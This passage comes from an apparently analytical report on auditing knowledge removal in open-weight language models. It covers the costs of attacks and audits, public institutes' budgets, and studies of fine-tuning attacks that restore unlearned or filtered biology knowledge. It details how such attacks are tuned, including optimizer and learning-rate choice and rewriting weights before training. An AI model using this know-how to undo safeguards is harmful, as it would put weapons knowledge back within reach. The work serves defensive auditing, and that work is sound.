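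Spreading a model over many machines also slows it down. The processors have to exchange results at every step, and each token has to travel to whichever machines hold the experts it needs. If the network is slow, processors sit idle while the attacker keeps paying rent. If the attack ran at 10% of peak speed, as the attacks on the small models did, it would take about 250 GPU-hours and cost $700.

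The engineering may cost more than the training run. Training software often needs changes before it works with a new model's design, and hardware fails. Even O'Brien and colleagues, whose models were much smaller and of an established design, thank a computing company for help with faults on their cluster. A team that rents 216 processors and spends three days getting everything to work will pay about $44,000 before the attack begins, roughly what it costs to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. An experienced team would do much of this preparation on a few machines, while a team new to large models could take weeks.

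A seven-figure budget becomes plausible for a model of this size. Training a replacement on 20 trillion tokens would cost $11.6 million by the formula, and considerably more in practice, so an attacker could spend a few million dollars on restoring the knowledge and still save money. Spending it all on one very long run would make little sense, though. Even at 10% of peak speed, a million dollars would buy enough compute to process about 430 billion tokens, equivalent to more than 2,800 passes through the WMDP biology papers. A model would probably stop learning anything useful from them long before that. The attacker would gain more by spending the money elsewhere, most obviously on finding a better attack.

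### One run and the search behind it

The prices so far are for an attacker who already knows which training settings work. Finding them usually takes a hyperparameter sweep, which repeats the attack under many combinations of settings and keeps the strongest result. The number of runs grows quickly with the number of settings. Testing every combination of five settings with four values each takes 4⁵ = 1,024 runs.

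At 34 GPU-hours a run, a full sweep on a *Deep Ignorance* model would cost an estimated $97,000, more than twice as much as training the model from scratch. On the trillion-parameter model, at 250 GPU-hours a run, it would cost about $720,000. Published attack costs can therefore mislead. The 34 GPU-hours that O'Brien and colleagues report cover the finished attack but not the tuning that came before it. Their pretraining costs give some idea of how large such extras can be. Pretraining one model took about $44,000 of computing at today's rental prices, while the contract for all the project's pretraining came to $476,000. Much of the difference paid for other versions of the model, but anyone building one for the first time would also have to pay for trial runs.

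An attacker can stop the sweep at the first setting that works. If a fraction p of the plausible settings works and each run costs c, an attacker trying settings at random will need 1/p runs on average and spend c/p. If one setting in a hundred works and each run costs $700, the average is $70,000. The auditor has to spend more, because a series of failed attacks is only reassuring if it was long enough to have found a working setting. A 95% chance of finding one requires about 300 runs, or $210,000. In practice, attackers and auditors can use failed runs to choose better settings, so they need fewer runs than a random search, but the auditor still has to continue after a typical attacker would have succeeded.

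Attackers also have to pay for the search only once. If the first team publishes its settings, the next team pays $700 for the run plus the cost of getting the machines to work.

To compare runs, an attacker has to measure success, which is easier in some subjects than in others. Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* describes attacks that made an AI agent better at hacking exercises. With eight H100 GPU-hours, costing less than $36, an attacker could raise the agent's success rate by over 40%. Hacking suits this kind of improvement, the paper explains, because the attacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked and can adjust the next attempt. An attacker working on biology gets no such feedback and could rank runs by their WMDP-Bio scores, but the run with the best score might not give the most help with a weapon. Finding out would require laboratory work or experts to grade long answers, and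 either would cost far more than the computing.

Wei uses a curve to show the best result for each amount of compute. An auditor could do the same for removed knowledge, plotting the highest score recovered after 10, 100 and 1,000 GPU-hours of searching. If the curve were still rising at 1,000 GPU-hours, the auditor would know that an attacker with slightly more compute could do better, which the compute figure for a single attack would not show.

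### Paying the people

Staff may be the largest cost. If a specialist costs an employer $20,000 a month, including overheads, ten specialists working for six months would cost $1.2 million. That is about the size of the well-funded team an auditor would have to account for. The full sweep on the trillion-parameter model, three days of setup and $200,000 for data bring the total to about $2.2 million. The final run costs $700, about 0.03% of the total.

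These sums are illustrative, and the staff figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. They still suggest that OpenAI's attacker is richer than a seven-figure budget implies, because Wallace and colleagues allow that much for GPU-hours alone and assume the attacker also has the expertise.

Both the attack and the audit are better measured in GPU-hours and months of skilled work than in dollars, because many attackers already employ the staff, own the processors or hold the data. These measures don't depend on whether a team rents or owns its machines, or on the price of an H100.

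## What public institutes and outside evaluators can spend

A well-funded team could use ten specialists and more than a million dollars of computing to attack a single model. The public bodies that might stand in for such a team have many other jobs, so they could spend only part of their budgets on testing whether knowledge has been removed.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation in the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year (about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound) and more than 100 technical staff. AI companies let it test leading models before release, when a bad result can still change the developer's plans.

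Those 100 people are spread across many research areas. AISI lists seven examples, from cyber misuse to AI's influence on people's views, and an even split would leave about 14 people for each. Only one of the seven, safeguards, is directly about whether protections against misuse hold up.

AISI has done some work of the kind a removal audit needs. In October 2026, it reported a test of data filtering in open-weight protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. AISI found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues studied a similar question in language models. The test suggests that AISI has people who know how to run fine-tuning attacks.

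AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing through two national programmes, the AI Research Resource and the exascale supercomputing programme. That figure covers machines shared with other researchers, although AISI's jobs go ahead of some of theirs. AISI doesn't say how many GPU-hours it receives, which is the number an auditor would need.

The difference matters most for large models. A full sweep of 1,024 runs on a trillion-parameter model would take about seven weeks on the 216 H100s it needs, or ten days on five times as many. Whether AISI could finish before a release date therefore depends on how much of a shared machine it can use, and for how long.

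Security may further limit which machines an auditor can use. An auditor who restores a model's knowledge of weapons has made a dangerous model, and a supercomputer with many outside users is poorly suited to storing it. In October 2026, AISI described changes to the security of its own testing systems and acknowledged that work remained.

### The US center and its unsettled budget

The American counterpart is a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In autumn 2026, the government renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Most budget documents use the older name.

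Published figures for CAISI's funding differ because some include a loan. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants Congress to give CAISI more money, puts the center's fiscal 2026 funding at about $15 million. Up to $10 million came from Congress, and the rest was half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* counts only the $10 million and calls it about one-eighth of the budget of the UK institute, AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, which fits the $15 million figure.

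The center could receive less than $10 million. The 2026 spending agreement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gave it "up to" that amount, while NIST's AI research as a whole was given "no less than" $55 million.

For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration requested $27 million for the center. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) breaks down the increase of about $16 million: $11 million for evaluating American and foreign AI systems, and $5 million for research and published evaluations of the most advanced models. The request would also fund 34 new AI positions, but it would cut NIST's funding for biotechnology measurement by $19 million, to $38 million. The center might therefore gain AI staff while NIST loses some of the biologists who could help them.

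Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by November 2026. It had passed none of the regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), and a stopgap law runs until 11 December. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes the negotiations as ongoing. House Appropriations Committee Democrats report that the House version would give NIST $725 million for research outside local projects, $119 million less than in 2026. If that version passes, any increase for the center will have to come from this smaller account.

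Meanwhile, the center may have less money than it did a year ago. The stopgap funds military construction largely at 2026 levels, and if the center is funded similarly, it would have up to $10 million a year. The loan covered only 2025 and 2026, so unless some of it is left over, the center has lost a third of its funding while waiting for an increase.

A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would write the center into law and authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. The House Science Committee added a new task for the center, assessing trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own.

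The center's problems go beyond money. Transformer reports that the White House removed its new director after four days in April and that the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June. By November it still had no permanent head, and AP's sources said its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a reported plan to transfer three of its senior officials. AP reports that some people expect closer ties to the president to bring the center more attention and perhaps more funding. But a removal certificate is useful to outsiders only if they can read it and trust that nobody softened the result, and an office that can't publish its findings would struggle to issue one.

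### What the money buys

IFP estimated the cost of two larger versions of the center. With $26 million a year, it could run basic evaluations and set baseline standards, while $84 million would cover all its tasks under the administration's AI plan. IFP based these figures on conversations with evaluation organisations and on staffing at comparable bodies such as AISI.

IFP bases its estimates on staff costs. It assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and a full cost of about $350,000 per employee. It adds 10% for other overheads, then sets contracts and grants at 10% of the resulting subtotal and computing at 8%. The whole budget is therefore 1.18 times the subtotal, and computing is 0.08/1.18, or 6.8%, of the total.

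Applying these shares to the two versions gives about $1.8 million and $5.7 million a year for computing. The table also applies them to the center's 2026 funding, although the center may divide its spending differently. The GPU-hour figures are based on the H100 rent of $2.80 an hour.

| Body | Annual budget | Staff | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million (about $88 million) | More than 100 technical staff | Priority access to shared public machines |
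| US center in 2026 | $15 million | About 33 (estimated) | $1.0 million, or 360,000 GPU-hours (estimated) |
| US center, IFP's limited version | $26 million | About 57 (estimated) | $1.8 million, or 630,000 GPU-hours |
| US center, IFP's equipped version | $84 million | About 185 (estimated) | $5.7 million, or 2 million GPU-hours |

OpenAI assumes an attacker with $1 million to $10 million of GPU-hours. Matching the low end would take everything the center can probably spend on computing now, or more than half of what the limited version could spend. None of the three versions could match the high end. Removal tests would also compete for computing with the center's other evaluations, including those of hacking and foreign models.

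The computing share in IFP's estimate may also be too low for a removal audit, which has to retrain the model hundreds of times, whereas most evaluations only run it. IFP describes testing robustness against attack as an open research problem on which many more staff could usefully work, and calls its staffing figures conservative because people outside government can do much of this work.

Outside evaluators are mostly at universities, non-profit organisations and small companies. IFP consulted such organisations for its estimates, so its cost shares are a rough guide to what they can spend. With the same costs, an organisation with 20 employees would spend $7 million a year on staff and about $620,000 on computing. That computing budget would not cover a full sweep on one trillion-parameter model, which costs $720,000. Many non-profits pay lower salaries, but processors would cost them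 just as much.

Public grants help a little. AISI has more than £15 million to give to outside researchers, and an earlier programme offered grants of up to £200,000 (about $266,000). A random search of 300 runs on a trillion-parameter model costs about $210,000, so the largest of those grants would have covered the search and left about $56,000 for staff. On a model the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, 300 runs would cost under $30,000, so a university group could do a thorough job.

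### Hiring people who know how to attack

An auditor also needs experienced attackers, who are hard for a government to recruit. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reports. He hoped they would come for "tours of duty", a few years of public service between other jobs.

IFP expects even ordinary technical staff to need pay at or above the top federal grade, and says senior researchers and team leaders would need more than that grade's cap allows. NIST can use special hiring powers to pay above the cap. Another amendment that Obernolte offered and withdrew would have allowed the center to hire enough technical experts to do its job.

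Both institutes have nevertheless attracted prominent researchers. AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who formerly led model alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer says the center is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. So a public auditor can probably find a few people as good as those on a well-funded attack team. It would have more trouble finding ten who are free to spend six months on one model, particularly if it is an office of perhaps 33 people that, according to AP, has been losing staff.

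Tours of duty are a particular drawback for this work because much of the skill in attacking a model is knowing which settings have worked on similar models. An institute whose staff leave every two years has to keep relearning this.

### What developers publish and what they must allow

Neither institute can compel a developer to submit a model. AISI has no direct regulatory powers, and according to Transformer, nobody at the leading American AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. Testing before release is therefore voluntary, and companies can limit how long it lasts and what the testers see.

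An open-weight model is easier to test without permission once it is public. The two institutes jointly assessed the hacking ability of one such model, Kimi K3, in 2026, but they did not test whether knowledge had been removed from it. An assessment after release also comes too late to keep removed knowledge from anyone who has already downloaded the weights. Private evaluators may also face legal trouble. Casper and colleagues note that some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise to leave good-faith researchers alone, and that some impose legal terms or technical obstacles against tests of their safeguards.

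Auditors can rarely build on developers' own tests. Casper and colleagues identified the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that released general-purpose models in 2025. They then searched the published documentation for each organisation's most downloaded model family for any mention of five kinds of safeguard. Only one of the ten, gpt-oss, came with a report of tampering tests, which check what a model can do after someone has modified it. Six described selecting training data for safety: two in no more than three sentences, three in about a paragraph and one in a dedicated section. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages.

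They also examined image and video models that people commonly use to make deepfakes, and found no tampering tests reported there either.

The count measures disclosure. Casper and colleagues stress that developers may have safeguards they did not mention, and they did not judge the quality of those described. Their sample also stops in October 2025 and includes one model family per organisation, so it would miss tests on a developer's less popular models. Even so, an auditor who wanted to check a developer's tests would have had something to check in only one case out of ten. For the others, the auditor would have to do the expensive work of designing the attack, collecting the data and finding workable settings from the beginning.

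### One model or a year of releases

Ten model families is a conservative estimate for a year's work. Some of these organisations release several families a year, and people on Hugging Face constantly publish modified versions. But an auditor would not need to certify all of them, since many developers don't claim to have removed any knowledge. The case for covering them all is that attackers can get the knowledge more cheaply from a capable model that still has it than by breaking another developer's removal.

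Computing is the easiest resource to match for a single model. The US center could probably afford a full sweep on a trillion-parameter model today, though it would take about 70% of the center's annual computing budget. A random search of 300 runs on each of ten models that size would cost $2.1 million, more than the limited version of the center could spend. Full sweeps on all ten would cost $7.2 million and exceed even the equipped version's budget. The cost would be far lower in practice, because several of the ten families that Casper and colleagues examined consist of small models. Ten full sweeps on models with about 7 billion parameters would cost under $1 million.

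People are scarcer. Ten specialists working for six months is five person-years, or $1.75 million at IFP's cost per employee. AISI could do this for one model with a tenth of its technical staff. Ten models would need 50 person-years, about half of what its technical staff can do in a year. The US center does not have that many people. Matching a standard state operation of about 100 people for a year would take roughly all of AISI's technical staff for one model. Later audits should need fewer people as the auditor reuses code and learns which attacks work, but a new model design can make much of that code useless.

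Data is the most reusable part of an audit. A collection of dangerous biology that takes experts months to assemble can be used to audit every model that year. Governments are also better placed than most attackers to assemble this data. IFP expects CAISI to develop its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with agencies such as the Department of Energy, which have their own specialists. A public institute might therefore match a well-funded team's data on every release, and perhaps come close to a state programme's, if those agencies share what they know.

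Public money does less to supply calendar time than any other resource. An institute has only as long as the developer allows before release, and ten developers may all want an answer in the same month.

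## Searching for the strongest attack on a limited budget

An auditor with a deadline and a fixed number of GPU-hours has to choose which attacks to run, and a poor choice can make a weak removal look strong. Casper and colleagues found that builders claimed resistance to tens of thousands of examples, but the best safeguards lasted several hundred steps against outsiders. Poor choices of attack probably explain much of this gap.

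The difference in units may explain part of the gap. At 16 examples a step, 10,000 examples make only 625 steps, only slightly more than the outsiders found. The gap is wider for typical methods. Casper and colleagues report that even leading unlearning and safety-training methods have repeatedly been undone within dozens of fine-tuning steps. Methods that survived several rounds of fine-tuning tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

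The outsiders probably succeeded because they chose better attacks. Computing power doesn't explain their success, since most of their attacks were no longer than the ones builders said their models had survived.

### Forty trials for every attack

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) presented a public toolkit for making this choice more systematically. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had published defences. Of their nine attacks, two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, as an ordinary customer might, and six on harmful data. The ninth changed the model's internal activity while it answered, without changing its weights.

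For each attack on each model, the researchers ran 40 trials with different training settings, or 7,560 trials in all. Search software picked the settings, using the results of earlier trials to guide later ones. An automated judge scored the attacked model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. From each set of 40, the researchers kept the trial with the highest score, provided that the model had lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general academic exam. Every model failed under its strongest attack, which produced a score above 0.74.

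Without the limit on lost ability, the search on one model, Qwen3-8B, selected a version whose exam score had fallen from 59% to 18%. That version agreed to harmful requests but had little ability left to carry them out.

No single attack was strongest on every model. One type of fine-tuning was strongest on 14 of the 21 models, so an auditor who used only that type would have underestimated the danger on the other seven. The error would usually have been small, because the three best attacks had average scores between 0.81 and 0.84. Larger models were no safer. In shorter searches of 30 trials, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.93.

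Another experiment by Hossain and colleagues suggests that a builder who tries only a weak attack can honestly report a success that outsiders cannot reproduce. They weakened one of the fine-tuning attacks, limiting it to 64 steps and making only 2% of its data harmful, then tuned the settings of two defences to resist it. On Qwen3-8B, tuning one of the defences, Booster, lowered the score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07, a nearly perfect result. But when they ran the same kind of attack at full strength, every version of both defences scored at least 0.82.

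### From refusals to removed knowledge

All of these tests concerned trained refusals, which are easier to undo than knowledge removal. The judge also checked whether answers were compliant, specific and convincing. An answer can be all three without being correct, so a model that knew no virology could score well by confidently making things up.

The result therefore says little about filtered models. It is a better guide to unlearned ones, which often still contain the knowledge.

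The method is easier to reuse here than the scores. An auditor of removed knowledge also needs several kinds of attack, a fresh search for each model and a limit on how much ability the model may lose. The limit serves a slightly different purpose here. A badly broken model can't do well on biology questions, so the auditor won't mistake the damage for a successful attack. But an attack might restore facts while harming the model's reasoning, which would make the model less useful to someone planning a weapon.

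The cost carries over less well, because restoring knowledge can take much longer than removing refusals. Nine attacks with 40 trials each make 360 runs per model. If each run took 34 GPU-hours, as the heaviest *Deep Ignorance* attacks did, they would cost $34,000 and use about 12,000 GPU-hours, which is three-quarters of the computing needed to train the same model from scratch. On a trillion-parameter model, at $700 a run, the 360 runs would cost $252,000.

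### When the attack is what failed

An attack may fail because its settings were badly chosen, not because the knowledge was removed well. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) showed how easily this can happen in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They used a 1-billion-parameter model that had learned the biographies of invented authors and then unlearned some of them. They measured the share of an unlearned passage that the model could complete word for word, on a scale from 0 to 1.

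One of their comparisons varied only the optimizer, the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its weights. Three of the five optimizer settings failed as attacks. Two of them recovered almost nothing from any of the unlearned models, and the third damaged every model so badly that the scores meant little. A fourth setting fell just short of the 0.10 gain that the researchers required to count a setting as effective. The fifth raised the score of a copy treated with the unlearning method RMU from 0.035 to 0.597. An auditor who happened to pick one of the failed settings might have certified that copy.

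All five settings used the same learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. Different optimizers need different rates, so the comparison shows that an untuned attack can fail, but the three optimizers that failed may still work when tuned. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues used other rates and succeeded with the optimizer that narrowly failed here.

Those experiments also allow a rough comparison between skill and compute. With the optimizer, data and attack length fixed, the RMU copy's score ranged from 0.047 to 0.611 depending on the learning rate. Training ten times as long at one reasonable learning rate raised the score from 0.461 to 0.999. On this small model, then, choosing the learning rate well mattered about as much as using ten times the compute.

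The choice of training data also mattered. Training on only one of six text collections recovered much of the removed knowledge. An auditor who tried each of the other five once, with everything else set correctly, would have failed five times and still had no evidence that the removal was sound.

### Ranking methods with one fixed attack

In their September 2026 study, Ataee and Triantafillou instead ran the same relearning attack on 11 unlearned copies of a model, with a cap of 500 steps and no search over settings. The attack read 50 documents five times, four at a time, which comes to about 63 steps unless the software split long documents. They chose cautious settings to see how easily the knowledge returned. They say that a stronger attack would recover more from every copy, and they make claims only about how the methods rank, not about how robust any of them is.

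A fixed attack takes little compute and tests every method the same way, so it suits a developer choosing between ways of removing knowledge. But low recovery doesn't always mean that unlearning worked. Five of the copies that had lost knowledge and still worked regained between 6 and 30 percentage points. Three others regained almost nothing because unlearning had barely changed them. Ranked by recovery alone, those three would tie for first place with the three copies that unlearning had ruined.

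Even the ranking of unlearning methods can depend on the attack. Chen and colleagues attacked two copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, one unlearned with RMU and the other with a method called NPO. After a mild attack that used none of the forgotten material, the RMU copy scored 0.058 and the NPO copy 0.085, so RMU looked slightly better. After an attack that included the forgotten material, the RMU copy scored 0.810 and the NPO copy 0.396. A developer who chose a method using the mild attack would have released the RMU copy, which was less resistant to the second attack.

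### The re-test of the *Deep Ignorance* models

Data filtering had looked much stronger than unlearning, since the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues retested one of them in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), with a small addition to the attack. Before fine-tuning, they rewrote some of the model's weights in a way that left its answers the same but changed how it responded to training. This took a single pass over those weights and needed no extra data.

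They also made the same kind of change to the unfiltered model, but in the direction that slows learning. The table gives each model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio questions after 293 updates, averaged over three random seeds. Held-out questions are ones the attack did not train on.

| Model | Questions used in the attack | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% |
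| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On the questions used in the attack, the rewriting erased the filtered model's apparent advantage. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance found in *Deep Ignorance* was simply an artefact of how the weights were written, and that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance. They later limit this conclusion to these runs and this budget, and the evidence fits the narrower version better.

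The held-out questions are the better test of recovered knowledge. On those questions, the rewriting closed about nine points of a nearly 15-point gap, leaving the filtered model six points behind.

Three runs are too few to tell how large the remaining gap is. The results varied by several points from run to run, so the six-point gap has a standard error of about three points. The true gap could be close to zero or as large as it was before the rewriting. The nine-point improvement is similarly uncertain, with a standard error of nearly four points.

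The comparison also favours the attacker's side, because it sets a filtered model whose training had been sped up against an unfiltered model trained at the normal speed. If the same trick also makes the unfiltered model learn faster, some of the gap would return. And 293 updates is about 3% of the number in the original attacks, which trained on biology papers instead of test questions. The re-test is therefore better evidence about the start of an attack than about how much training it would take to restore the whole subject.

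Even so, the result should worry an auditor. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on the full WMDP-Bio test, so the filtered model could have scored 45.3% before the rewriting without recovering any biology knowledge. Its 54.0% afterwards is harder to explain this way. An auditor who ran only the ordinary attack could have missed the difference, even though finding it required almost no resources.

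In the last row of the table, the slowed model, which had trained on all the biology, did slightly worse on held-out questions than the filtered model under the same attack. Slow recovery under one attack therefore can't establish that knowledge is absent. A developer could even produce such a model by accident, if a harmless-looking training step left the weights in a form that learns slowly.

### How many trials are enough

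The earlier figure of about 300 random trials assumed that 1% of settings work. Suppose instead that 2% of the settings in the auditor's range would restore the knowledge. Each trial then misses with probability 0.98, and 40 independent trials all miss with probability

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45.

An auditor who stopped there would fail to find a working attack 45% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, the number of trials n has to satisfy 0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so

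n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3,

or 149 trials. The table repeats the calculation for other shares, with costs for a trillion-parameter model at $700 a run.

| Share of settings that work | Chance that 40 trials all miss | Trials needed to cut that chance to 5% | Cost of those trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 29 | $20,000 |
| 5% | 13% | 59 | $41,000 |
| 2% | 45% | 149 | $104,000 |
| 1% | 67% | 299 | $209,000 |
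| 0.5% | 82% | 598 | $419,000 |

Nobody knows the share of working settings in advance, but the auditor can use the same formula to calculate which shares are unlikely after a run of failures. If 7.2% of settings worked, 40 random trials would all fail only 5% of the time. So 40 failures are good evidence that the share is below about 7%, but not that it is below 2%.

Forty trials in Hossain and colleagues' toolkit should find more than this, because the software uses earlier results to choose which settings to try next. That helps when scores rise gradually as the settings approach a good combination. It helps much less when nearly every setting recovers nothing, because the earlier results then don't show where to look. The two optimizers that recovered almost nothing in Chen and colleagues' tests would have given the software very little information.

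The calculation also assumes that the range includes some settings that work. A search over only learning rates and optimizers would never try rewriting the weights before training, however many trials the auditor ran. Compute cannot replace skill here, because more compute only lets the auditor sample more points from a range chosen from experience.

### A procedure for the search

It makes sense to spend the first part of the budget on varied attacks. An auditor will learn less from trying ten slightly different learning rates than from trying ten attacks that differ in their data, their optimizer, the weights they change and what they do to the model before training. The attacks should also include methods other than fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues note that several other modifications can weaken a model's safeguards, including merging it with another model, deleting some of its weights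 and compressing it. They say nobody has yet studied these as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant methods.

These early attacks can be short. Suppose the auditor's budget covers 40 full-length runs and 2% of settings work. Running 40 settings to the end would use the whole budget and include a working setting only 55% of the time. The auditor could instead try 160 settings at one-sixteenth of the full length, which uses as much of the budget as ten full runs. Continuing the best 40 to a quarter of the full length would use at most the equivalent of ten more, and finishing the best ten would use at most another ten. This leaves at least a quarter of the budget unused, and the 160 settings would include a working one 96% of the time.

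The auditor risks dropping an attack that starts slowly. This risk is greatest for filtered models, which may need a lot of training before their scores move at all. The auditor can use some of the remaining runs to train a few randomly chosen discarded settings to full length. If one overtakes the settings that were kept, the early rounds were too short.

There is some evidence that choosing attack settings based on early results works better than choosing them at random. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested attacks on trained refusals. They found that 20 settings chosen at random from 96 achieved about 60% of the full search's success, while ten settings that had done best on a separate set of prompts achieved about 85%.

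Before counting a failed attack as evidence, the auditor should check that the attack works on an unprotected model. This is harder to check for removed knowledge than for refusals, because an unprotected model already knows the biology and will score well even after an attack that does nothing. The auditor needs to see the model learn something, such as the answers to new questions in the attack's training data, without losing its general ability. In the re-test by Rosati and colleagues, the unfiltered model reached 68.9% on the attack's own questions, which shows that the model could learn from the attack.

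For a more demanding check, an auditor could apply RMU, a removal method that attackers have reversed many times, to a copy of the original model and confirm that each attack restores the knowledge. If an attack can't undo RMU, its failure against a better removal is little evidence that the knowledge is gone. The settings that pass this check may not be the strongest against the model under audit, so the auditor still has to run the search on that model. Hossain and colleagues repeated their search for every defended model for the same reason.

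The auditor also has to check how much of the best result was luck. If scores vary by five points from run to run, as they did in some of Rosati and colleagues' tests, the best of 40 equally good attacks will score about 11 points above their average. Some of that gap may be a real gain, because an attacker could also keep a lucky run and publish the weights. Testing the winning model on fresh questions shows whether its higher score came from recovered knowledge or from lucky guesses on the first set. Repeating the attack with new seeds shows how often an attacker could expect the same result.

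### When to stop

The search can end early if an attack succeeds, meaning that it restores more knowledge than the auditor and developer agreed to allow while the model stays useful. Deciding when to stop if no attack has succeeded is harder. The auditor should set a rule for this before the first run, because a team that is short of time will be tempted to stop after a week of failed attacks.

The auditor could use the table of trials to decide how many to run, based on the share of working settings it wants to be able to rule out. To rule out a share of 2%, it would need 149 trials with no success, each long enough for a working setting to succeed.

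This rule treats every attack as either a success or a failure, but scores usually vary by degree, and a longer search will often find a slightly higher one. If an auditor runs n random trials and an attacker runs m from the same range, the probability that the attacker finds the best result is m / (m + n). An attacker who runs as many trials as the auditor has a 50% chance, and one who runs ten times as many has a 91% chance. The auditor cannot afford enough trials to bring this chance close to zero.

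Tracking how much the score improves is more useful than estimating the chance that it will improve. The auditor can record the best score confirmed on fresh questions after 40, 80 and 160 trials. A reasonable rule is to stop when doubling the number of trials raises that score by less than the usual difference between two runs of the same attack. If the score is still climbing when the money or time runs out, the search is unfinished, and the auditor should report the best result as a minimum.

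## Judging attacks larger or later than those tested

An auditor whose attacks all fail knows only that those attacks failed within its own budget. A better-funded team might run the same attacks for ten times as long, or think of one that the auditor missed. Copies of the weights will also still exist in three years, when the same attacks may cost much less. The auditor has to judge what its failed attacks imply about these larger and later ones.

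### Recovery time

The auditor needs to estimate how long an attack takes to work. For a single attack, Rosati and colleagues count the weight updates until the model's average error on the attack's data falls to a chosen level. An auditor can choose a test score instead, such as 60% on WMDP-Bio. The recovery time τ(θ; A) is then the smallest number of updates after which attack A brings a model with released weights θ to that score, or infinity if the model never reaches it.

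Attackers choose their own attack, so the auditor needs the smallest recovery time over the whole family F of attacks that the attacker could run:

τ_F(θ) = min τ(θ; A), taken over every attack A in F.

This minimum is the robust recovery time. No auditor can run every attack in F, so tests can only give an upper bound on this time. If three attacks restore the knowledge after 8,000, 5,000 and 3,000 updates, the robust recovery time is at most 3,000, but an untested fourth attack might need only 40. More tests can lower the bound, but they cannot show that it has reached the true minimum.

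The estimate can be far too high even when the attacks differ in only one setting. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked a copy of Llama-3.1-8B protected by TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated attacks. Under the gentlest of five training settings, the copy scored 31% on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps, barely above its starting score of 29%. Under two of the other settings, it passed 60% after about 66 steps.

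They also attacked the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model. Under one setting it had not reached 60% after 510 steps, but under another it reached 60% after about 126. O'Brien and colleagues had reported that their filtered models resisted 10,000 steps. The two studies used different attacks and scored the models differently, so the figures don't contradict each other, but an auditor who had read only the earlier study would have expected recovery to take much longer.

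The number of updates is also an incomplete measure of the compute an attack uses, because an attacker may prepare the weights before training starts. Rosati and colleagues count only the updates after this preparation, and note that a certificate about compute has to include the preparation too.

### Runs that end without recovery

An attack run that ends without restoring the knowledge shows only that the recovery time is longer than the run. Statisticians call such a result censored. For example, the recovery time for each 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* is some unknown number of steps above 10,000.

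A censored run sets a lower limit on the recovery time of the attack that the auditor ran, but not on that of any other attack. An auditor who has only censored runs therefore has neither an upper nor a lower limit on the robust recovery time. One successful attack sets an upper limit, however many others fail. If 39 attacks are still unsuccessful after 10,000 updates and one succeeds after 600, the robust recovery time is at most 600.

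The auditor can judge longer attacks only with a recovery curve, which plots the model's score against the length of the attack. Chen and colleagues measured these curves on their 1-billion-parameter model by training for between one and ten passes through the attack's data. They attacked the copies unlearned with RMU and NPO, and a copy treated with their own method, which deletes the weights most closely tied to the forgotten material. They also attacked a model that had never seen the biographies.

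The table gives the share of a forgotten passage that each model could complete word for word. The forecasts in the last column come from extending a straight line through the scores after one and three passes.

| Model | Before the attack | 1 pass | 3 passes | 10 passes | Forecast for 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 0.035 | 0.461 | 0.792 | 0.999 | Above 1 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.085 | 0.137 | 0.255 | 0.820 | 0.67 |
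| Weights deleted | 0.062 | 0.120 | 0.203 | 0.752 | 0.49 |
| Never saw the biographies | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.097 | 0.365 | 0.20 |

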